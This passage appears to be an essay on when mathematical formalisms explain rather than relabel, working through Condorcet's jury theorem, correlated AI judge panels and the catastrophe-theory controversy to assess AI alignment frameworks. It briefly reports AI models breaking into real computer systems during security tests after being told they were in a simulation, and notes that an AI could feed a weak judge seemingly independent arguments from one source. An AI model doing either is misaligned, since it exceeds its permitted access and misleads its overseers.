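# When Formal Theories Add Insight: Past Mathematical Overreach and the Judging of AI Alignment Theories

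## When mathematics explains and when it only renames

A formalism is a set of mathematical definitions and theorems meant to describe something in the world. Newton's mechanics is one, and so is probability theory when an insurer uses it to price a policy. Over the last eighty years, researchers have applied several formalisms well beyond the problems they first solved, including cybernetics, information theory and catastrophe theory, a branch of geometry whose promoters in the 1970s applied it to embryos and prison riots. People learned new things from some of this work, but some of it only restated familiar opinions in symbols. Both kinds contain definitions and correct proofs, so outsiders have trouble telling them apart. The same difficulty now arises in research on artificial intelligence.

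AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems do what people want. Developers have to train a system on something they can score, and the score is rarely the thing they care about. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) describes a content recommender that is meant to benefit its users. Its makers leave "benefit" undefined and measure success by time spent on the platform, so content that leaves people angry or addicted scores well because it holds their attention. Alignment methods remain imperfect in late 2026. Anthropic reported in September that its Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests, after the testers had told them they were in a simulation.

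A formal alignment framework is a formalism meant to help explain why AI systems do what people want, or to help ensure that they do. Testing shows how a system behaved in the cases tested, whereas a theorem can cover untested cases or prove that no method of a certain kind will work. *Computational Complexity Theory*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute, asks for both kinds of result. It also expresses the hope that formalising some intuitive idea about AI security will do for the field what entropy did for information theory.

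### What a proof secures

An applied formalism has three parts. The definitions fix how the symbols behave inside the mathematics, the theorems follow from the definitions, and the interpretation links the symbols to the real things they stand for.

The three are easy to tell apart in the framework that Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) present in *Alignment via Generalization*. They define a requirement as a way of scoring a system, a range of situations in which to score it, and a threshold for an acceptable score. They measure failure as the squared excess over the threshold, on a scale from 0 to 1. Developers draw some requirements at random from a large population and train the system on them. The misalignment gap is how much worse the trained system does on the whole population than on the requirements it trained on. By one of their theorems, 3,506 freshly drawn requirements and about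 70,000 examples are enough to estimate this gap to within 0.1 with 95 percent confidence.

The interpretation is that this population of requirements represents what people want. For a self-driving car, one requirement might concern full stops at stop signs and another might concern rare hazards. The proof neither uses nor establishes this interpretation. If the population leaves out requirements about cyclists, the theorem is still true and the estimate is still within its margin, but the car may endanger cyclists. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua list choosing requirements that faithfully capture people's intentions among the problems they have not solved.

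So a proof establishes only the theorems. A definition can be useful or useless, but it can't be proved. An interpretation is a claim about the world and needs ordinary evidence. Checking the proof by computer doesn't change this, and the limit matters more as machines make proofs easier to produce. *AutoAssumption* (2026), which uses proofs checked by the program Lean to search for better algorithms, notes that Lean compares each proof with the problem statement, but a person still has to confirm that the statement means what the field means by it. Levine describes a version of this failure in which a tool produces a correct formal proof of something weaker than the mathematician intended.

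### Relabelling, and what else a formalism can do

Relabelling means restating an assumption in mathematical terms without drawing a new conclusion, ruling out anything new or providing a new measurement. The mathematics may be correct, the claim may well be true, and the notation may be convenient. But the restatement gives no further reason to believe the claim, even though it often seems to.

A formalism that does more than relabel adds at least one of four things. It may have a consequence that nobody foresaw on writing down the premises. It may exclude something, so that a possible observation would show that the formalism does not fit. It may supply a quantity that different people can measure and agree on. Or it may expose an assumption that ordinary speech had left unspoken, by making clear that the conclusion fails without it. (This last is really a new conclusion too, only a conclusion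 about the argument.)

Levine reports an unforeseen consequence that he found deeply surprising. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. Suppose the players are programs that can read each other's code, and one called FairBot cooperates if and only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. Barász and colleagues proved that FairBot cooperates with a copy of itself, even though it might seem that each would wait for the other forever. Their proof uses Löb's theorem, a result in logic: if a formal system can prove "if S has a proof, then S is true", then it can prove S. Here S is the sentence "both FairBots cooperate". If S had a proof, each FairBot would find it and cooperate, so S would be true. The system can verify this reasoning, so by Löb's theorem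 S has a proof.

The definition of FairBot does not settle whether any such proof exists, and intuition suggests that none does, so the result counts as more than relabelling. Löb's theorem does not help with the question of interpretation, which is whether real AI agents will ever deal with one another by reading code and searching for proofs.

### Condorcet's jury

A simpler example shows all four contributions, and most of it needs only multiplication. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, published a theorem about groups that choose by majority between two options, one of them correct. *Jury Theorems*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sets out the modern form, which has two premises. Every voter has the same probability of being right, which is greater than one half, and the voters are statistically independent, so learning that one was right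 gives no information about whether another was. If both premises hold, the majority's chance of being right increases with the (odd) size of the group and approaches certainty.

If three voters are each independently right with probability 0.6, all three are right with probability 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216. Exactly two can be right in three ways, each with probability 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.144, for a total of 0.432. The majority is right in both cases, so its chance of being right is 0.216 + 0.432 = 0.648. The same calculation gives about 0.753 for eleven voters. Neither number was an assumption, and someone who believed only that groups judge better than individuals could not have worked out whether three mediocre voters gain five percentage points or twenty.

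If each voter is right with probability p and wrong with probability q, a majority that leads by d votes is right with probability 1/(1 + (q/p)^d). *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) applies this formula to people who consult several AI systems at once. Oddly, once the lead is known, the size of the group doesn't matter. When p is 0.6, a one-vote majority is right with probability 0.6, the same as a single voter, whether the vote is 2 to 1 or 501 to 500. In the group of three, the whole gain over one voter comes from unanimous verdicts, which are right about 77 percent of the time.

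The majority's accuracy can change if each of the three voters is still right 60 percent of the time but their votes are no longer independent. If they always vote alike, the majority is also right 60 percent of the time, and the extra voters add nothing. If all three are right 40 percent of the time and only one is right the rest of the time, with each voter equally often the one who is right, the majority is right only 40 percent of the time. If exactly two are right 90 percent of the time, with each pair equally common, and none is right the other 10 percent, the majority is right 90 percent of the time. Individual competence by itself therefore determines very little about the majority's accuracy, and the everyday argument for majorities also relies on an assumption of independence that people seldom mention.

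The independence premise is also hard to satisfy. Voters who never speak to each other may still share evidence, a language and a method, so a lying witness can mislead them all at once. A weaker premise requires only that their votes be independent once the shared evidence is held fixed. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, voters must then be better than chance even when that evidence is misleading, and they usually are not. The entry also argues that because enormous crowds are not infallible, the theorem's second conclusion, that they are, gives us a reason to doubt its premises.

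AI developers now use panels of models to judge the output of other models, and the assumption that the judges err independently can be measured. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The test had 1,000 items, and the majority view of 100 human annotators counted as the correct answer. When Kohli simulated judges with the same individual error patterns voting independently, the panel was right about 94 percent of the time. The real panel was right 72.0 percent of the time, and its best single member 71.8 percent. All nine models were wrong together on 51 items, where independence predicts fewer than one. Competent and independent judges could not plausibly have produced these votes, so the mathematics excludes that description of the panel.

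Kohli also measured the dependence between the judges' errors, which had an average correlation of 0.391. By a standard formula from survey statistics, the panel of nine was worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, independent votes. At that correlation, a panel of any size would be worth at most about 2.6.

A majority vote can be less accurate than the best voter alone. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of fifteen models reached 84.3 percent accuracy and the best model alone reached 90.5, because models that missed a question chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time. But voting can still help when errors are shared. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) describes three classifiers for speakers at city council meetings, all built on one AI model and therefore not independent. Their majority was right 87.7 percent of the time,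 more often than any of the three alone. When voters aren't independent, Condorcet's theorem no longer settles whether voting will help, but it does show why we should check how their errors are related.

The same assumption appears in alignment theory. Some proposals for supervising very capable AI systems have the systems argue for claims in front of a weaker judge. UK AISI notes that proofs of these proposals' soundness sometimes need uncorrelated pieces of evidence, and it lists how to tell when evidence is uncorrelated among its open problems. An AI system could supply many arguments that look separate but come from one source.

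By contrast, most people would accept the invented formula trust = honesty × competence, but it only relabels what they already believe. It seems to have consequences, such as that an adviser with no honesty deserves no trust, however competent, but that belief is the reason to choose multiplication in the first place. Someone who thought otherwise could write a sum, or take the smaller of the two quantities, and nothing in the formula would show they were wrong. No observation can conflict with the equation until somebody explains what an honesty of 0.7 would be and whether two people measuring it would get the same figure. Separate procedures for measuring all three quantities would improve the formula, because it would then exclude most combinations of results and could turn out to be wrong.

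### Schwartz's warning

Jacob Schwartz, the mathematician who founded the computer science department at New York University's Courant Institute, explained why such formulas persuade in his essay "The Pernicious Influence of Mathematics on Science". It appeared in *Logic, Methodology and Philosophy of Science*, the congress proceedings edited by Nagel, Suppes and Tarski (1962). The philosopher Karl Popper called the essay wonderful, and the economist David Glasner posted long extracts on his blog, Uneasy Money, in *Jack Schwartz on the Weaknesses of the Mathematical Mind* (2019).

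Schwartz's main complaint is that mathematicians take their premises literally. A physicist who writes down an equation for the hydrogen atom knows that it is an approximation and keeps in mind the many small terms it leaves out. The mathematician turns the physicist's convenient simplifications into axioms and reasons from them as if they were exactly true. The danger is that the physicist comes to believe them too, and stops asking what would happen if they were slightly false. Schwartz also observed that "an absurdity in uniform is far more persuasive than an absurdity unclad," and people can elaborate any idea mathematically, whether or not it is sensible.

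Schwartz's best example comes from physics. A gas left to itself is nearly always in equilibrium, with even pressure throughout, and many explanations of this, including one in a textbook by Schwartz himself, gave a central place to a theorem of George Birkhoff. Birkhoff proved that, under a condition on the system's dynamics, the long-run average of a quantity such as pressure is the same for every starting arrangement of the molecules, except for a set of arrangements that has zero volume in the space of all of them. Using this result requires the assumption, which most accounts left unstated, that a set with zero volume has zero probability. Schwartz argued that anyone who accepts this assumption must also accept that sets of very small volume have very small probability. Direct calculation shows in simple cases that arrangements far from equilibrium occupy a very small volume, so the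 assumption explains why the gas is nearly always in equilibrium without any need for Birkhoff's theorem.

Schwartz said at the start that he would keep to the negative side, and the jury theorem suggests what this leaves out. He quotes the economist John Maynard Keynes, who complained that mathematical economists assume strict independence between factors and lose all authority when that assumption fails, while a writer of ordinary prose can keep the necessary reservations in mind. The complaint fits the AI panels very well. But taking independence literally let Kohli calculate 94 percent and compare it with 72 percent. The saying "several heads are better than one" gives no figure to compare with a result, and other people can't easily check reservations that a writer keeps in his head.

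Seven tests, each drawn from a past success or failure, help distinguish an explanation from an absurdity expressed in mathematics: removal, transfer, neutral-name, exclusion, assumptions, measurement and specification.

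## Catastrophe theory and the work its theorem did

Catastrophe theory deals with systems in which a gradual change in a cause produces a sudden change in its effect. The French mathematician René Thom developed it in the 1960s, and the British mathematician Christopher Zeeman named it and did the most to popularise it. In this theory, a catastrophe is any sudden change of state, such as the snap of a plastic ruler when someone squeezes it from both ends and then pushes on the bulge. The theory rests on a classification theorem whose proof is sound. Critics asked whether the theorem contributed anything when Zeeman and others applied the theory to animals, governments and prisons.

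### What Thom proved

The theorem concerns systems that settle at a local minimum of a quantity called the potential, as a marble settles in a dip. The potential depends on state variables, which adjust by themselves, and on control variables, which change slowly or are set from outside. For the marble, the state is its position and the controls determine the shape of the ground. An equilibrium is a state where the potential has zero slope. The bottom of a dip is a stable equilibrium and the top of a hump is an unstable one. If the controls change until the marble's dip flattens out, the marble rolls to another dip.

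Thom asked how many essentially different ways there are for dips and humps to merge and vanish. *Thom's Catastrophe Theory and Zeeman's model of the Stock Market* (Robbin, 2013) gives the answer for two controls. Near an equilibrium, almost any smooth potential behaves in one of three ways. The equilibrium may shift a little as the controls change. A dip may meet a hump and vanish with it, which is a fold. Or two dips and the hump between them may merge into a single dip, which is a cusp. The cusp also has an upside-down version, with two humps and a dip. With up to four controls there are seven types, the "seven elementary catastrophes" that made the theory famous. With five controls there are eleven, according to *The Rise and Fall of Catastrophe Theory Applications in Economics* (Rosser, 2003), and with more than five the list is infinite.

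The later quarrel was about the theorem's conditions. The system must have a smooth potential and settle at a minimum of it. A beating heart never settles, so the list of seven does not cover it. The controls must be few. The potential must also be generic, which roughly means that it does not depend on a coincidence. A ball balanced above two perfectly symmetrical valleys does depend on one, because the slightest tilt of the ground favours one valley. Robbin explains why this condition is less restrictive than it seems: a generic potential stays generic under any small enough change, and any potential can be made generic by an arbitrarily small change.

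Finally, the result is local, which means that it describes some neighbourhood of a point without giving the neighbourhood's size. It also holds only up to a change of coordinates, so we may have to stretch or bend the axes smoothly before the potential takes its standard form. These changes preserve the number of equilibria and the way they merge, but not numerical values. An engineer can therefore use the theorem to show that two thresholds meet in a cusp, but not to find the load at which they meet.

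Under these conditions, the theorem implies a large simplification that few people would have guessed. A system may have a thousand state variables, but if only a few controls are at work, all the sudden changes take place in one or two combinations of those variables, and the rest change smoothly. Ian Stewart, a mathematician at the University of Warwick, stressed this simplification in his contribution to Johnson and Lacher's *Catastrophe Theory* (1983), a report for the US Navy.

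### The cusp, worked through

The standard cusp has one state variable, x, and two controls, a and b. Its potential is

V = x^4/4 − bx^2/2 − ax.

The equilibria are the points where the slope is zero, so x^3 − bx − a = 0. A cubic equation has one or three real solutions, except in borderline cases where two solutions coincide. In those cases the slope of the slope is zero too, so 3x^2 = b. Substituting this into the cubic gives 27a^2 = 4b^3. There are three equilibria when 4b^3 is greater than 27a^2, and the middle one is an unstable hump between two dips. On a graph with axes a and b, the boundary of this region consists of two curves that meet at a = b = 0 in a sharp point, which gives the cusp its name.

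When b is fixed at 3, the condition becomes 108 > 27a^2, so there are two dips whenever a lies between −2 and 2. If a starts at −3, where there is only one dip, and increases slowly, the state rises gradually until a reaches 2. There the cubic is x^3 − 3x − 2, which factors into (x + 1)^2 (x − 2). The double solution at −1 is where the dip and the hump merge. Once a passes 2, that dip is gone and the state jumps from −1 to 2. If a is then lowered, the state stays in the upper dip until a reaches −2, where it jumps from 1 to −2.

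| a | State while a rises | State while a falls |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | −2.10 | −2.10 |
| −2 | −2.00 | 1.00, then jumps to −2.00 |
| −1 | −1.88 | 1.53 |
| 0 | −1.73 | 1.73 |
| 1 | −1.53 | 1.88 |
| 2 | −1.00, then jumps to 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 2.10 | 2.10 |

This dependence on the direction of travel is called hysteresis. Knowing that a is 0 and b is 3 isn't enough to tell whether the state is −1.73 or 1.73, because that depends on the earlier values of a.

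Three more features follow from the same equation. Behaviour is bimodal, meaning that some settings of the controls allow two stable states. A middle zone is inaccessible, since at b = 3 no stable state lies between −1 and 1. Small differences can also grow large, which Zeeman calls divergence. For example, when b rises from −1 to 3, the state ends at about 1.73 if a is held at 0.01, but at about −1.73 if a is held at −0.01.

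This story assumes, in addition to the potential, that the system stays in its dip until the dip disappears, even when a deeper one is available. If it always moved to the deepest dip, at b = 3 it would jump between −1.73 and 1.73 at a = 0, whichever way a was moving, and there would be no hysteresis. Water usually behaves like this. In his 1976 *Scientific American* article *Catastrophe Theory*, Zeeman notes that at a given pressure water normally boils and condenses at the same temperature, and that it takes special care to heat the liquid past its boiling point.

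### Potentials derived from known laws

In physics, somebody usually knows the potential before catastrophe theory enters. Take two rigid rods of length L, with a springy hinge of stiffness k joining them end to end, and squeeze the outer ends together with force P. If the hinge rises so that each rod tilts by a small angle θ, the spring stores energy 2kθ^2. The squeezing force gives up energy 2PL(1 − cos θ), which is close to PLθ^2 − PLθ^4/12. A slight upward push F on the hinge gives up about FLθ. Adding these together gives

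V ≈ PLθ^4/12 − (PL − 2k)θ^2 − FLθ.

This is the cusp potential with different constants. The push F corresponds to a, and PL − 2k corresponds to b. With no push, the rods stay straight until P reaches 2k/L and then buckle up or down. We can measure k by bending the hinge on its own, and so predict the buckling force before squeezing the rods. Zeeman's example is a continuous elastic beam, which Leonhard Euler analysed in the 18th century. A beam that has buckled upward eventually snaps downward if the load on top keeps growing.

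The calculation needs only school calculus, but Thom's theorem adds an answer to Schwartz's worry about mathematicians who never ask what happens if their axioms are slightly false. Real rods are a little crooked, and real hinges are not perfect springs. Because the cusp is structurally stable, small enough errors of this kind shift and bend the thresholds without changing how they fit together.

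Zeeman built a toy that illustrates the same point. He pivoted a cardboard disc at its centre and attached two rubber bands near its rim, fixing the far end of one and leaving the far end of the other free to move. When the free end moves smoothly, the disc turns smoothly in most places but swings over suddenly at certain positions of the free end, which form a diamond with four cusps. Robbin admits that he has no good formula for the energy in the rubber bands, but he doesn't need one, because the theorem implies that if every blend of two candidate formulas is generic, the two resulting machines behave in the same way, up to a change of coordinates.

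The theorem is even more useful in optics. The bright curve that sunlight makes on the surface of a cup of coffee is a caustic, a line along which neighbouring light rays bunch together. Robbin derives such curves from a wavefront, which light leaves at right angles. For a given spot on the surface, V is the distance from that spot to each point along the wavefront. A ray reaches the spot from exactly those points where V has zero slope, and the spot is on the bright curve when two of these points merge. Here the controls are the two coordinates of the spot, and the potential V is a distance, so nobody had to invent it to fit the pattern.

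It follows that, for almost any shape of wavefront, caustics on a flat surface consist of smooth arcs and cusps, though separate arcs may cross. Tracing rays would give the caustic of one particular cup, but it could not establish this pattern for every slightly dented cup. The exceptions are the coincidences that genericity excludes. For example, light from a perfectly circular wavefront can focus at one point, but Robbin's formula for an ellipse gives a curve with four cusps, however close the ellipse is to a circle. Zeeman reports that the physicist Michael Berry used more complicated catastrophes to predict new results about caustics and fluid flow, and then confirmed them by experiment.

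### Surfaces posited from behaviour

Zeeman's best-known model has no such derivation. Konrad Lorenz, who studied animal behaviour, had suggested that rage and fear both drive aggression in dogs, and that an observer can judge a dog's rage by how far it opens its mouth and its fear by how far it flattens its ears. Zeeman used rage and fear as the controls and behaviour as the state, on a scale from retreat through cowering and growling to attack. A dog that is only angry will probably attack, and one that is only afraid will probably flee. A dog that is both may do either, but it is unlikely to stay neutral. Zeeman inferred from this that behaviour follows the folded surface of the cusp. In the model, an angry dog that grows steadily more afraid keeps attacking for a while and then suddenly flees, and a frightened dog that grows angrier cowers for a while and then suddenly attacks.

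The model of war has the same shape. Isnard and Zeeman offered it among a few "modest examples" meant to interest social scientists in the theory. In the version in Zeeman's article, the control variables are the threat a nation faces and the cost of fighting, and the state variable is the nation's policy, on a scale from surrender to full-scale attack. When threat and cost are both high, the public divides into hawks and doves. The government keeps adjusting its policy to gain support. Such a nation may make one concession after another and then suddenly declare war, or escalate a war as its costs rise and then suddenly give in.

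Zeeman and four co-authors also modelled prison riots, in two papers from 1976 and 1977 listed in the London Mathematical Society's *Sir Christopher Zeeman Archive*. The controls were tension and alienation among the inmates, and the state was the level of disorder. They plotted records from Gartree, an English prison that had riots in 1972, on a plane with tension and alienation as its axes. Such a plot can count against the model only if something other than the riots fixes the position of the cusp, because a modeller who is free to draw the cusp wherever the riots happened will get a fit.

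In all three cases the reasoning runs in the opposite direction from physics. *Applications in the social sciences* (1980), a textbook chapter, openly describes the procedure. Nobody can write down equations of motion for a person or a crowd, so the modeller looks for sudden jumps, hysteresis and the other features, supposes that catastrophe theory applies, and then chooses variables and fits a surface. The chapter also describes an advantage of this approach. We can often tell that someone has become angrier, but "twice as angry" makes little sense, and a theory whose conclusions still hold when the axes are stretched suits such data.

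Thom defended the general approach in *Continuous models*, a passage from his book on the theory. He describes his method as assuming that some unknown differential model underlies a process and drawing conclusions from its existence alone. This would be impressive if we could not reach those conclusions otherwise. Zeeman was more cautious about his models of animal behaviour than his reputation suggests. He wrote that the dog model did not yet explain the behaviour and had only restated the question more abstractly. He then suggested that stable states of the brain might explain it, but conceded that brains also have rhythms, which the seven catastrophes don't cover.

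### Did the theorem do any work?

The mathematicians Hector Sussmann and Raphael Zahler thought that Thom's theorem contributed nothing to the war model. *A critique of applied catastrophe theory in the behavioral sciences* (Sussmann and Zahler, 1978) treats the model as typical of its kind. It argues that the model's catastrophes only restate the fact that discontinuities exist, that the model uses no deep mathematical results, and that Thom's theorem is by its nature uninformative for applications. The paper was part of a wider controversy that also covered Zeeman's model of stock-market crashes.

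We can check the first charge by stating the war model without geometry. Suppose that when threat and cost are both high, most people want either to fight or to give in, and few want anything in between. Suppose also that the government changes policy only in small steps, each of which must gain support. A government that has been appeasing its enemy will go on appeasing as the threat grows, even after the hawks outnumber the doves, because a small step towards war would please almost nobody. It will stop only when support for appeasement is gone, and then it will go all the way to war. The same argument in reverse explains a sudden surrender.

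The sudden change and the delay both follow without Thom's theorem. Sussmann and Zahler were a little unfair to say that the model *only* restates the discontinuity, since the delay is derived from the two suppositions rather than assumed, but anyone can derive it in a paragraph of prose.

The best reply on Zeeman's behalf is that the cusp connects features that would otherwise look unrelated. Zeeman says that if one of the five features (bimodality, jumps, hysteresis, inaccessibility and divergence) appears in a process, we should look for the other four. This is a serious reply, because a formalism that links separate observations can turn out to be wrong. In his example of nesting reef fish, a fish fleeing a larger intruder turns to fight once it gets close enough to its nest, and a fish chasing an intruder away gives up once it gets far enough from the nest. The model predicts that the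 first distance is smaller than the second, and a biologist could measure both.

The reply succeeds only if the link between the features comes from the cusp, but much of it comes from other assumptions. In ordinary conditions, boiling water shows a jump without hysteresis. So would a government that simply followed the majority, since it would go to war when the hawks passed 50 percent and make peace when they fell below it. The delay comes from assuming that governments move in small steps, which is a claim about politics. The prediction about the fish likewise comes from assuming that a fish tends to keep doing what it is already doing.

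Bimodality doesn't guarantee a cusp either. Rosser points out that jumps, hysteresis, bimodality and inaccessibility can all occur with the fold, which has only one control, and that the cusp adds divergence. Seeing the first four is therefore not enough reason to expect divergence. In the worked example, if b were stuck at 3 and the second control had no effect, the thresholds would stay at −2 and 2 for every value of that control and never meet.

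The theorem does contribute something if we add the observation that a dog that is barely angry and barely afraid seems to pass smoothly between mild aggression and mild submission. If there are two thresholds when the emotions are strong and none when they are weak, the thresholds must meet somewhere in between, and by Thom's theorem they generically meet in a cusp. In the standard potential the thresholds lie at a = ±2(b/3)^(3/2), so cutting b to a quarter narrows the gap between them to an eighth. Close to the meeting point, the power of 3/2 stays the same under any smooth change of coordinates. Nobody would predict that power by reasoning about dogs in words. But testing it would take precise measurements of rage and fear, and Zeeman's article reports none.

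Stewart, in his paper for Johnson and Lacher, defends the dog model on other grounds. Critics had objected that aggression is too complicated to measure on a single scale. Stewart answers that the single scale comes from the theorem, not from a simplification by Zeeman. However many variables describe the dog, two controls can make only one combination of them jump in the manner of a cusp. He is right about the theorem, but it applies to the dog only if the dog's behaviour comes from a potential and only two controls are effectively at work, and nobody had shown either. Stewart half concedes the second point when he observes that a physicist can purify copper and hold its temperature constant before measuring its resistance, but "no one has yet been able to purify a dog".

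So Sussmann and Zahler were right about the war model but went too far in criticizing the theorem, which is informative about caustics and rubber bands, where people have independent grounds for believing in the potential. Their complaint about the lack of deep mathematics also seems irrelevant. Condorcet's jury theorem yields surprising figures from a few multiplications, and we could still learn nothing new about war from a model that used all of Thom's proof.

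### The removal test

The exchange suggests a way to examine other formalisms. A reader can state in ordinary words the conclusion and everything the argument assumes about the world, then check whether the conclusion follows without the mathematics. If it does, the mathematics was not a reason to believe the conclusion, though it may have helped someone think of it. If it doesn't, the reader needs to find the step that only the mathematics can supply, because the argument supports the conclusion only where that step's conditions hold.

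The test applies to one conclusion at a time. Without Thom's theorem, the sudden declaration of war still follows from the suppositions about voters and governments, but the claim about every dented coffee cup does not obviously follow from the laws of light. The test is also easy to misapply by accident, because many conclusions seem to follow from common sense once somebody has pointed them out. It is fairer to give the assumptions to someone who hasn't seen the conclusion and ask what they would expect.

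In two results from AI alignment and the theory of agents, the mathematics supports conclusions that common sense alone would not. Without Löb's theorem, there is little reason to expect two copies of FairBot to cooperate. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's framework gives the number of fresh requirements needed to measure how far a system falls short, whereas common sense suggests only that a system that meets many randomly chosen requirements will probably meet most of the others. But if someone cited the framework only to show that training on more requirements is safer than training on fewer, the theorem would add no more to their argument than the cusp added to the theory of war.

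## The attack on catastrophe theory and what survived it

At the height of the fashion for catastrophe theory, Thom received two or three new models in the post every week. By about 1990 he was getting one a month. He gives these figures in *To Predict is not to Explain* (Thom, 2010), a book of interviews first published in French in 1991. In the meantime, a few critics had ruined the theory's reputation with arguments, some sound and others that now look weak.

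### How opinion turned

Thom traces the first resistance to 1974, when Zeeman presented his models to the International Congress of Mathematicians in Vancouver. The talk drew heavy media coverage, but people also remarked that the models seemed to have no mathematical content. The public attack came in 1977, when Gina Kolata published "Catastrophe Theory: The Emperor Has No Clothes" in *Science*, and Zahler and Sussmann attacked the applications in *Nature*. In 1978 the two mathematicians followed with a hundred-page critique in the philosophy journal *Synthese* and the shorter paper on the war model.

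That November the *Bulletin of the American Mathematical Society* published Stephen Smale's critical review of Zeeman's collected papers, *E. C. Zeeman, Catastrophe theory* (Smale, 1978). According to Rosser, Smale had been in close contact with Thom and Zeeman in the early 1970s and had encouraged the economist Hal Varian to study the theory.

Zeeman, Stewart and others defended the theory in letters to *Nature*. Michael Berry, the physicist who had tested predictions about caustics, contributed *In support of catastrophe theory* (Berry, 1977), and Zahler answered with *Catastrophe theory reply* (Zahler, 1978). A parody of the critics appeared in 1979 under the names Fussbudget and Snarler. The mathematician John Guckenheimer wrote one of the supporting letters, but he had also published a serious technical objection in 1973. Rosser counts Guckenheimer's 1978 essay on the controversy among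 the more balanced accounts.

Thom thought the opposition came mainly from applied mathematicians in fields such as fluid mechanics, who had equations they could solve and did not want to exchange them for vague descriptions. He called their reaction professionally motivated, and it may have been, but that doesn't make their objections wrong.

### Which charges were sound

The lack of a potential was a serious problem. If a system runs straight downhill on a potential, any two of its state variables must affect each other's rate of change equally. Foxes and rabbits don't, because more rabbits make the fox population grow faster, while more foxes make the rabbit population grow more slowly. Changing the units can't make these effects equal, because they have opposite signs. A model with a single state variable avoids this problem, since any smooth rule for one variable has a potential, but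 then the modeller has to show that nothing else affects how that variable changes.

Yves Balasko, an economist who had used catastrophe theory himself, concluded for this reason that it would have few proper uses in economics. The economist Hans-Walter Lorenz suggested in 1989 that a weaker condition might be enough, that some quantity always falls as the system moves, even if the system doesn't take the steepest way down. Rosser agrees that many models meet this condition but notes that we can't generally show that a purely qualitative model does.

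In 1973, Guckenheimer objected to models that use time as a control variable. The theory assumes that a control can stay nearly constant while the state settles, which time cannot do. Thom replied in 1983 that a catastrophe can sit inside a larger system that includes time, provided that the larger system cuts cleanly across the set of catastrophe points rather than just touching it. This works in principle, but Rosser points out that the condition would be very difficult to check in practice.

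The critics were also right about some of Zeeman's numbers. The prison study measured "alienation" as punishment plus segregation, and "tension" as sickness plus applications to the governor plus welfare visits, so a flu outbreak would have counted as a rise in tension. Critics also attacked the study's statistics, and Rosser accepts most of the criticism of the study. But bad measurements in one study are no reason to think that the variables in another can't be measured.

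Sussmann and Zahler went further and argued that any surface can be made to fit a set of points, so a local estimate can never confirm the shape of the whole surface. Rosser says that, taken literally, this would rule out all nonlinear statistics. It would also rule out fitting straight lines, since infinitely many curves pass through any finite set of points on a line. Statisticians deal with the problem by limiting the number of adjustable constants and by testing the model on data they did not use to fit it. The argument is a fair objection to drawing the cusp wherever the riots happened, but not to fixing the form of the model first and then making a prediction that could fail.

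Some other complaints matter less. The critics were right that the seven elementary catastrophes are a small part of the ways systems can change abruptly, but this refutes only people who thought the list was complete. They also objected that important papers had appeared in conference proceedings without peer review, a complaint Rosser now finds petty.

Critics of the social models generally argued that the qualitative ones were useless and the quantitative ones were badly done. They were often right about the quantitative models at the time. But they dismissed the qualitative models too hastily, because a qualitative model can still make testable predictions. Zeeman's model, for example, predicts that a reef fish will give up a chase farther from its nest than the point where it turns to fight. Observing fish give up closer to the nest than that point would refute the model.

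### The stock market and the missing rational traders

Zeeman's stock-market model of 1974 was the earliest published application of catastrophe theory to economics. It has two kinds of trader. Fundamentalists know what a share is worth, and buy when the price is below that value and sell when it is above. Chartists follow trends, buying as the price rises and selling as it falls. The state variable, J, is the rate at which prices are changing, so an equilibrium is a steady rise or fall rather than a particular price. The controls are the excess demand of each group, meaning how much more it wants to buy than to sell. In the standard cusp, fundamentalist demand corresponds to a and chartist demand to b.

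The market has one equilibrium when chartists have little influence, but it can have two when they have more, one with prices rising and one with prices falling. Suppose b is 3 and prices are rising. As shares become overpriced, the fundamentalists sell and a falls below zero, but prices keep rising until a reaches −2, where J jumps from 1 to −2 and the market crashes. Frightened investors then stop following trends, which lowers b and brings back the single equilibrium.

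The standard equation also relates the size of the crash to the strength of the chartists. If b is only 0.75, the crash comes when a reaches −0.25, and J falls from 0.5 to −1. If b is four times as large, the boom withstands eight times as much selling by fundamentalists, and the drop in J is twice as large. The exact figures depend on how we scale the variables, and measuring J, a and b in a real market would take a separate project.

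Zahler and Sussmann called the model unscientific because its chartists lacked rational expectations, meaning they did not make the best possible forecasts from the information they had. A rational trader who understood the model would sell before the crash. This objection had plenty of support in 1977 because financial economists especially favored models in which all traders were alike and rational.

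In 1983 the economist Roy Weintraub raised a different objection, that chartists would need upward-sloping demand curves, buying more of something simply because it costs more. He cited George Stigler's claim that nobody had ever found a real case of this. Rosser answers that Weintraub confused a shift in the demand curve with its slope. A chartist who sees the price rising expects it to rise further and wants more shares at every price, so the whole curve shifts but can still slope downward.

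Economists' opinions then changed. In 1986 Fischer Black suggested in his presidential address to the American Finance Association that markets might contain "noise traders", who trade on something other than real information. On October 19, 1987, the Dow Jones index of American shares fell by 22 percent. By 2003 Rosser was describing models with several kinds of trader as commonplace, and he reports that the people building them increasingly cited Zeeman. Many of these modelers agree with Zeeman that a market's stability depends on the balance between fundamentalists and chartists.

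Rosser concludes that "a historical wrong has been righted." He isn't a neutral judge, since he had extended Zeeman's model himself to explain why prices often drift downward before a crash, as they did between August and October 1987. But he is surely right that the critics rejected the model for a bad reason. They treated an assumption then popular in economics as a requirement of science.

However, the later work supports Zeeman's assumption about traders, and few of the later models use catastrophe theory explicitly. The removal test gives a similar result here to the one it gave for the war model. If enough people buy because prices are rising, a boom can continue after shares have become too expensive, and it can turn into a crash when those people start to sell. This explanation doesn't need Thom's theorem. The model was better economics than its critics thought, but the cusp may have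 contributed little to that.

### Thom concedes

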